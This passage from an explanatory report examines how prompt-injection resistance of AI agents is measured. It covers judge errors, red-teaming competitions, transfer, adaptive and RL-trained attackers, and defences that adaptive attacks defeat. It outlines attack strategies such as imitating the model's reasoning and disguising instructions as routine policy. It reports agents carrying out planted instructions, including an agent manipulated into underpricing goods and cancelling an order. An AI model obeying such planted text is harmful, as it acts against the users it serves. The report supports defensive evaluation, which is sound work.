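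Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let α now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

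For current agents, whose true rates are often below 1%, false positives are the greater concern. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and the judge recognises every real success but counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge's errors are independent, a scenario in which every attack fails has an 87% chance of being recorded as a success at least once in 200 attempts.

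### Useful work and false alarms

A resistance score needs to be paired with a measure of how much legitimate work the agent still completes, because a useless agent that ignored everything it read would also resist every indirect injection.

Anthropic measures both refusals of malicious requests and completion of permitted ones in a test of how its models respond to users in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 looks slightly safer than Opus 5 on refusals alone, with 92.37% of malicious requests refused against 89.00%, but it completed only 91.55% of the permitted requests, many of which involved legitimate security work, while Opus 5 completed 99.82%. An equivalent injection test would record how often the agent finishes the user's task, both when the content contains an attack and when it doesn't.

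A detector's false alarm rate also matters because real attacks are rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless tool results, and one in 100,000 results contains an attack. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack. An agent that makes 300 tool calls in a long job would have about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm. These alarms matter more if the detector blocks the agent than if it only adds a warning, as Anthropic's probes do.

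### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate also depends on where the attacks came from. A fixed attack set is written in advance and run unchanged against every model, so it is easy to repeat and gives every model the same test. But the choice of attacks affects the scores. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues assembled a set from attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran it against all of them. The success rate was 2.5% against Opus 4.5, five times the model's rate in the competition, and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model is also at a disadvantage if some of the attacks came from its own failures, although an attack that worked on a model once doesn't always work on it again.

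Fixed sets also become less useful over time, because models can learn to recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues found.

A transferred attack is developed against one model and then used on another. Such attacks are realistic because an attacker can practise on a model that is cheap to query before trying the real target. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks transfer much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test that transfers attacks from weak models to a strong one can therefore make the strong model look safer than it is.

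Anthropic's coding result for Opus 5 has a related limitation. Shade, the attacker, had a large advantage because it had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but it had trained against earlier models. Its 0.56% success rate therefore measures how well attacks learned on those models transfer to Opus 5, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

An adaptive attacker tries attacks on the target itself and revises them according to the results. In CAISI's experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the user tasks and tested them on others, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, so neither rate describes current agents, but the low success rate of known attacks was a very poor predictor of how the model would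 fare against new ones.

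## How do current models fare against a fixed set of attacks?

Using a fixed set of injection attacks from Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds about 2% of the time against the best current models and more than 90% of the time against the weakest model. The attacks in such sets come from public competitions that reward people for breaking agents, so what a score means depends on how those competitions work.

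### How the competition worked

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Anthropic proposed the competition, and OpenAI, Meta and the British and American governments' AI security institutes also contributed advice.

The 41 scenarios covered three kinds of agent. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, healthcare or home automation; in 15, it worked on a code repository; and in 8, it operated a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario was an unfinished transcript with one gap in a place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement. The participant filled the gap, and the model continued for a single turn, which could include several tool calls. In most scenarios, the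 attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

The website gave the models random names, so participants did not know whose model they were attacking. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the results, which matters because Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run on their public endpoints. The rates are therefore for models with little added protection, and a product with its safeguards on might do better.

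### What the attackers achieved

Participants succeeded in attacking every model. Their attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 (about 60 of 12,000 attempts), 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios that counted.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.82% of attempts), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were instead most vulnerable in computer use, where attacks succeeded in 16.2% and 1.1% of attempts, respectively. Gemini's rate there was nearly twice its rate with tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding was safer because those scenarios came from transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training.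 If they are right, a model's low rate in coding is a poor guide to its rate in less familiar work.

The researchers sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful, planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the agent to suspend its critical judgement worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening punishment in 4.0%. The average over all attempts was 3.2%, so the choice of strategy alone made little difference. The success of imitated reasoning fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of a text largely by its style.

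The wording mattered more. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. One participant wrote all 63 successful attacks that used it.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) emphasises that successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. However, participants could reuse an attack that had already worked, so a steady rate can come from exploiting a few weaknesses repeatedly. The sharpest rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 came when participants discovered templates that worked widely. After about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, participants had found no working attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

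### Attacks carried from one model to another

Gray Swan built a fixed set of 2,679 attacks from the competition by taking up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. It then ran the set against the 13 original models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

These rates depend heavily on which models the attacks had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or xAI's Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1 to 5% of the time, and those that had beaten weaker models worked even less often. Only attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 itself worked more than 10% of the time. Just 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from Opus 4.5, because so few had worked on it. A set with more attacks that had beaten strong models would have given Opus 4.5 a much higher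 rate.

Attacks that had already beaten Opus 4.5 also raised its rate. About 67 attacks succeeded against it in the rerun, and at least 22 of them had probably beaten it before, because attacks taken from the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half of the time. Gemini 3 Pro hadn't taken part in the competition, so none of the attacks had been selected for beating it. That may account for part of the gap between its 16% attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%.

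Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on strong models transfer so well because they exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler possibility is that only very good attacks beat a strong model, and very good attacks work on most models. The 44 attacks, which came from a small number of skilled people, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a developer can't assume that an attack that works on a competitor's stronger model is harmless to its own.

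### Does a more capable model resist better?

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but a correlation of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.3). With 13 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would be significant by the usual test, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate link.

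Comparisons between individual models suggest that training matters more than general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Among Claude models, resistance rose with capability, but Anthropic may also have changed its safety training between models.

### What the rates leave out

Dziemian and colleagues ran all but three of the models with thinking disabled, meaning the model answered without first working through the problem at length. Current agents usually think before they act. In the rerun, 30% of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded with thinking and 35% without it, but this is a small difference from one model.

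The agent also had only one turn, so an attacker could not build up to a request over several exchanges. In separate tests by Cisco, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 3.6% of the time in a single turn and 16.2% over a longer conversation, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Switching on reasoning cut the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. The attacker in these tests talked to the model directly, so the figures can't be applied to planted text.

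Participants chose their own targets, so effort was uneven, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. However, most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. The broad ranking is therefore more reliable than any single model's success rate.

The rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and an expert with the same information could do better. They also exclude harmful actions that the agent disclosed to the user. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants had more information than real attackers usually do, but these two limits make that claim too strong.

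All 13 models now have successors, so the competition is most useful as a source of attacks and a guide to how models fail.

### The later benchmark

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, and developers now cite fixed sets of attacks from these competitions. The set in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Like the competition, it covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the scores for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

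| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The 15 attempts are different attacks from the set.

Small differences at the top of the table mean little. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, which is about two attacks out of 1,130. If each scenario had about 40 attacks and Gray Swan ran each attack once, two successes in the same scenario would give a score of 2.2%, and two in different scenarios would give 2.7%. One more success could add a percentage point, which is more than the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to attribute to chance, since Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% is about 35 successful attacks.

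Another weakness of the comparison between companies is that the competitors' public endpoints may have had safeguards, while the Claude models ran without any. If so, the competitors' models would have scored worse without them, so this flaw cannot explain Claude's lead.

Other differences could favour Claude. After the competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Gray Swan held back part of the data to keep the test fair, but a developer that trained on the data it received could still learn to resist attacks similar to those held back. OpenAI also received such data, so any advantage depends on how much each company used it. The choice of models in the competition also affects the results, because a model is at a disadvantage if many of the attacks were developed against it.

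### Newer models and an independent test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports results on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first half of 2026. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, a saved version of the model with some protections in place, but does not say which ones. The 8.5% figure therefore reflects a product's resistance more closely than Anthropic's figures for models without safeguards, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how closely. OpenAI also does not say whether Sol had the same protections, so the improvement may come partly from safeguards rather than entirely from training.

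Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both, and its attack success rate was 20.0% on Opus 5's set and 27.0% on Astra's. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the same set, while Astra's was a little under a third. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better, even without safeguards. But the comparison assumes that the extra attacks in OpenAI's set would affect all models in similar proportion, and the results on transfer make that doubtful.

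In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing results in the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for these tests itself and keeps full editorial control over them, unlike the private evaluations it sells to developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. At the other end, attacks on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

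Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it tests, but the tracker shows no obvious sign of favouritism. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, yet an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that when a company hosts an open-weight model itself, it depends on whatever resistance the developer trained into the model. A customer of a closed model may also benefit from filters on the developer's servers. If such filters were running during the tests, they account for part of the gap between closed and open-weight models.

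A determined attacker can still succeed against Argon, despite its score of 2.3%. Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive agents did so in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries.

### Why one model has several scores

Single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 have at least three reported success rates, which could all be correct because they come from different sets of attacks. The rate was 0.5% in the competition, an average that includes beginners' failed attempts. It was 2.5% in the rerun, because every attack in that set had already succeeded against some model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a rate of 4.7% on a third Gray Swan benchmark, which used especially strong attacks.

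The range of success rates widens further when attackers get more attempts. On the third benchmark, the success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula for independent attempts predicts more than 99% within 100, so here too the scenarios probably differed greatly in difficulty.

Developers also test different versions of a model. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Reasoning settings, safeguards and the success criterion can also change a score. Some developers report different kinds of test. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reported results from Gray Swan's tools and a browser test, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported results from an internal test of connected apps.

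The most reliable comparisons are between models that faced the same attacks under the same conditions. In one such test, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, from 5.5% to 2.0%. Even this may overstate the progress, because a newer model can be trained on attacks that its predecessor never encountered.

### Longer tasks and plainer attacks

People competed to write Gray Swan's attacks, and the agent usually encounters them near the end of a task. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents 40 long tasks, such as fixing bugs, setting up software or organising files, in which they could read a planted instruction at any point. The researchers wrote 56 attack scenarios by hand, with goals such as stealing credentials, altering data, gaining extra privileges, disabling safeguards or installing malicious software. In all but six, the planted text simply sits at the end of an ordinary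 file or output.

The agents ran in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which a model's only tool is one shell command per turn. The study covered 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no added defences. In those undefended runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to a language-model judge, and 15.4% according to a program that looked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file.

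| Model | Success, by model judge | Success, by program | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
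| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

The table shows eight of the 19 models. None of the 19 is a current flagship and several are small or old, so the average is weak evidence about today's best agents. The lowest rate, Sonnet 4.6's 3.2%, is also misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against reading the low rate as resistance.

GPT-5 rarely carried out harmful actions in the competition, but about a quarter of the much plainer attacks in INFUSE succeeded against it. It often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step of the user's task, carried it out and then finished the task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have missed the attack.

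Several differences between the tests could explain the higher rate. INFUSE doesn't require concealment, and its judge counts partial compliance. Some of its attacks, such as a note in a manual specifying a particular version of a software package, also resemble the project instructions that agents routinely have to follow.

Both measures of success also have errors. The program sometimes counted as a successful attack something the agent would have done anyway. The judge, GPT-4o mini, missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks that human reviewers identified in a sample, although the researchers had deliberately filled part of it with difficult cases. A panel of three models agreed with the human reviewers much more closely.

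As in the competition, capability predicted resistance poorly. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was only −0.28. Success rates differed far more by task, from 4.6% for image processing to 51.6% for technical writing. Attacks on one security task succeeded 49.1% of the time, so models weren't reliably cautious even when the subject was security.

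### The effect of the harness and of added instructions

Results from Mini-SWE-Agent may not hold for commercial products. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded there and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which give the model structured tools. The attack succeeded again in only 102 (22%).

The product harnesses probably made some attacks less effective, but part of the decline has other explanations. Attacks that worked once can fail when repeated in the same harness, as Gray Swan's reruns showed. Some agents also completed few of the user's tasks in the new harnesses. GPT-4o mini completed only 14% in Codex CLI and 21% in Claude Code, and an agent that gets stuck early may never read the planted text or act on it.

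The researchers also tested whether better instructions could protect a model. Their "instructional hardening" puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow only that text. After every command, a short reminder tells the model to ignore any instructions in the output. This cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

The starting rate was high because the researchers chose tasks on which attacks often worked. They tested five small or inexpensive models with 20 attacks on at most ten tasks. For four of the models, they tested hardening on only seven of those tasks. These limits are unlikely to explain the whole reduction, given its size, but the reduction may not be the same on the full benchmark or for a current flagship model, which may have learned the same rule in training.

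Hardening also changed how often the agents completed the user's task. The completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, possibly because the model spent less effort on the attacker's task, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Marking outside text with labels was less effective than hardening, and attacks still succeeded about 26% of the time. With the general safety classifiers Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, the attack success rate was about 44%.

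Meta also trained a version of Llama, called Meta-SecAlign, to resist injections. This training reduced the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model from 29.6% to 7.8%. But in Gray Swan's competition, where people could try one attack after another, Dziemian and colleagues counted Meta-SecAlign 70B among the open-weight models that were generally less robust.

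## What happens when the attacker adapts?

Attacks on the model Meta-SecAlign succeeded far more often when the attacker could adapt. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as email, banking and travel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a 96% success rate against the same model with a program that revised its attack texts based on the results.

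### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

In every attack, the attacker proposed some texts, scored them by how the target responded, and used the promising ones to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop using calculations on the model's internals, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrote the best texts so far, and an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the attack method they expected to work best.

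| Kind of defence | How it should work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions mark or repeat what the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (3) | The model learns to resist similar texts | 96 to 100% |
| Detectors (4) | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks (2) | The system runs a test that the attacker doesn't know about | 95% for one, every case for the other |

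The detectors failed partly because many successful texts looked like routine office policy. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text.

One of the hidden checks, MELON, runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text. The search got past MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked and in 95% when the attacker did, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

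These figures don't show what resources an attack needs, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker generous computing power. In the detector tests, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not get. Two of the training and prompting defences were meant to stop jailbreaks rather than injections. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The study does establish that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks was almost no evidence of resistance to a capable attacker.

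The human competitors together broke every scenario in a subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them. This compares a crowd's combined efforts with those of one program, so we can infer little from it about a typical person. But a developer who tested only with software in 2025 would have missed weaknesses that people could find.

Nasr and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image recognition, where researchers spent years publishing defences that others soon broke. Training a model on attacks prepared in advance did not produce lasting resistance. Training helped only when a program kept developing new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against the kinds of attack the program used.

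### Training the attacker

Attackers can also train a language model to write better injections. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-Hammer, which does this with reinforcement learning. The training requires only the success or failure of each attempt, so it can target models whose weights are secret. Kurakin and colleagues credit RL-Hammer with successful attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but note that attackers trained this way tend to produce similar texts.

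*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker that OpenAI built. It started from GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which attacker and defenders train against each other. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as leaking private data, and one place where it may write, such as an email body or a search result. Like the attacker OpenAI built for its Atlas browser, it can test and revise drafts before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if this version works and stays within the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

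When GPT-Red trained against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders. The whole training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-Red model, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from Gray Swan's competition, compared with 13% for the human participants. Part of this advantage comes from practicing on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks, and much better when it could try drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

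GPT-Red has also beaten a live system. In OpenAI's office, an agent built by Andon Labs ran a vending machine and took messages from customers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. These were direct injections because the attacker posed as someone entitled to give the agent instructions.

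Training against GPT-Red greatly reduced some known weaknesses. One family of direct injections imitates the model's own reasoning, which was the most successful strategy in Gray Swan's competition. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

### What does a score against a training partner show?

OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that resistance to indirect injection in its GPT-Red tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or to about an eighteenth. The 96.23% is presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 just under 4% of the time.

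Reporting this kind of test as a rate per query makes the defender look more secure than it is. GPT-Red sends drafts and improves them, so the average can include many early attempts that had little chance of working. If GPT-Red needed exactly 100 queries to break each scenario, the defender would resist 99% of queries but fail in every scenario. Even if the queries were independent and the scenarios equally hard, a failure rate of 0.21% per query would give an attacker with 150 queries a 27% chance of at least one success.

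The training history matters more. GPT-Red trained by attacking models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red can revise its drafts during a test against GPT-5.6, which makes the test harder than a fixed set of attacks. But the test still measures resistance to an attacker that GPT-5.6 has already trained against, and whose weights have never adjusted to GPT-5.6. Shade, the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test, was in the same position.

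OpenAI tested whether the resistance extends beyond the training material. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets, and all of agentic coding, out of the robustness training so that it could test the model on them. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on these tests, and 89% at best. Some of the failures were probably grading errors, and OpenAI had picked attacks that worked on earlier models. Still, a failure rate of at least 11% is far higher than the 0.05% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's direct injections.

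None of the old human attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeeded against GPT-5.6, after OpenAI corrected one grading mistake in the results. GPT-Red still succeeded in nearly 4% of attempts in the same kind of scenario.

Outside tests confirm part of the gain. On Gray Swan's newer set, attacks succeeded about a third as often against Astra as against Sol. OpenAI measures success on a single attempt and Gray Swan measures success within 15, so the ratios needn't match. Still, training against GPT-Red most likely makes a model better at resisting injections in general, and especially those from GPT-Red.

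To learn how much better, a tester would have to keep training the attacker against the new defender and measure again. OpenAI has not published results from such a test for Astra, but academic researchers have done something close to it with other models.

### Attackers trained in stages

Failed attacks can make a model look safer than it is. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to attack GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, smaller models in the same family as Sol. They used two existing training methods, RL-Hammer and their own PISmith. Neither produced an attacker that succeeded even once, so a tester could easily have reported both targets as fully resistant.

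The attackers had failed to learn because training had almost no successful attacks to reinforce. PISmith writes a group of K attacks on each task and compares the ones that worked with the ones that didn't. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both kinds is 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. When s is almost zero, nearly every group consists entirely of failures.

Yin and colleagues got around this by training the attacker on GPT-5 Nano, then Luna, then Terra, each harder to attack than the last. Each target had to be weak enough for the attacker to succeed occasionally at the start. After training on Nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough to begin training on Terra. That training raised its success rate within ten attempts to 45.0% across the benchmark, compared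 with 1.6% when the researchers left out the Luna stage.

The benchmark, AgentDyn, has 560 test cases in which agents shop, do everyday tasks or work on GitHub. The next table gives the results for the final attacker.

| Target | Did the attacker train on it? | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
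| Qwen3.6 27B with SecOPD | No | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2.9% | 7.3% |

SecOPD is a training method designed to resist adaptive injections, so its 87.1% is a particularly poor result. The attacker trained only on the GitHub cases, which make up about a third of the benchmark. Excluding those cases from the results lowers its success rate against Terra within ten attempts from 45.0% to about 39%, so memorising them explains little of its success.

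The same attackers also worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark they had not trained on. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against both Luna and Terra. Within ten attempts, the attacker whose training ended with Luna succeeded against Luna in 72.5% of cases, and the one trained on Terra succeeded against Terra in 29.9%. Raising Terra's reasoning effort from low to high only reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 48.4% to 43.6%.

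The tests on Meta's Muse Spark are the closest thing to the missing experiment on Astra. The attacker from the Terra stage broke Muse Spark 1.2 in 35.5% of cases within ten attempts. Yin and colleagues then trained the attacker on Muse Spark 1.2 itself, and the rate rose to 82.3%. Meta said the next version, 1.3, resisted injections better. The Terra attacker did succeed less often against it, in 22.0% of cases, but the attacker trained on version 1.2 succeeded in 73.9%. Testing a model only against attackers that have never trained on it, or on a close relative of it, can make it look much safer than it is.

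For the same reason, the table doesn't reliably show how much better Sol resists attack than Luna and Terra. The attacker had trained on both of the smaller models but never on Sol, because Yin and colleagues couldn't afford the queries. Just before it began training on Terra, the attacker could break 6.1% of the GitHub cases on that model within ten attempts. The final attacker broke 16.7% of the same cases on Sol, also without having trained on its target. The attacker had improved by then, so the higher rate doesn't show that Sol is weaker than Terra. But Sol's 7.3% attack success rate across the benchmark would probably rise a good deal if the attacker trained on it.

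All of these results are for models without a product's safeguards, and most of the targets are smaller, cheaper versions of a flagship. But the attacker is also small, with about four billion parameters, and anyone can download the model it started from.

### A swarm of attackers

The Google DeepMind study by Kurakin and colleagues used a group of general-purpose models as the attacker, without training them for the task. Sixteen agents worked in eight teams of two, and each agent could query the target at most 20 times, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario. Agents could post notes for their team, read summaries of the other teams' notes and look up the best attacks so far. Each team also received a strategy from a list the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model.

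In each of the 100 synthetic scenarios, a user asks for something that takes several tool calls, and the attacker can add text to the result of the last call. The attacker wants the agent to make a single call to a tool from an unrelated field. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attack succeeds if the agent next logs a set of blood pressure and heart rate readings.

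Google switched off the safeguards around its models. The targets reasoned at length before acting, and the attackers could not see this reasoning. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
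|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Every target did worse against Argon than against the Flash models. The top row matters most for judging a developer's safety claims. If Google had tested Argon only against attacks from its Flash models, it could have reported no successful attacks in 100 scenarios. The usual calculation would then have put the true success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. With a better attacker and the same number of queries, the success rate was 13%.

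The three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted attack in only one scenario at full budget, although all three score well on ordinary benchmarks.

Argon was a better attacker because its agents checked the shared results more often and moved sooner to whatever was working. They were also better at making the unwanted call look like a necessary part of the user's task, and at wording it so that the target didn't become suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models good at injection also tend to be good at other kinds of hacking, because Argon scored far higher than the other attackers on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. This is a guess, since there were only five attackers to compare and Argon was far ahead on both measures.

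The headline figures may understate the danger in two ways. The swarm started each scenario with the same list of strategies, whereas real attackers remember what worked last time. When the researchers had Argon attack with an initially empty list and add to it after each success, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 5% of scenarios, down from 34%. They did not report this test with Argon as the target. Hiding the target's reasoning also helped the defence. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's reasoning as it attacked, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%.

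The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't show whether Argon resists better than Astra or Opus 5.

### Do harmless goals overstate the danger?

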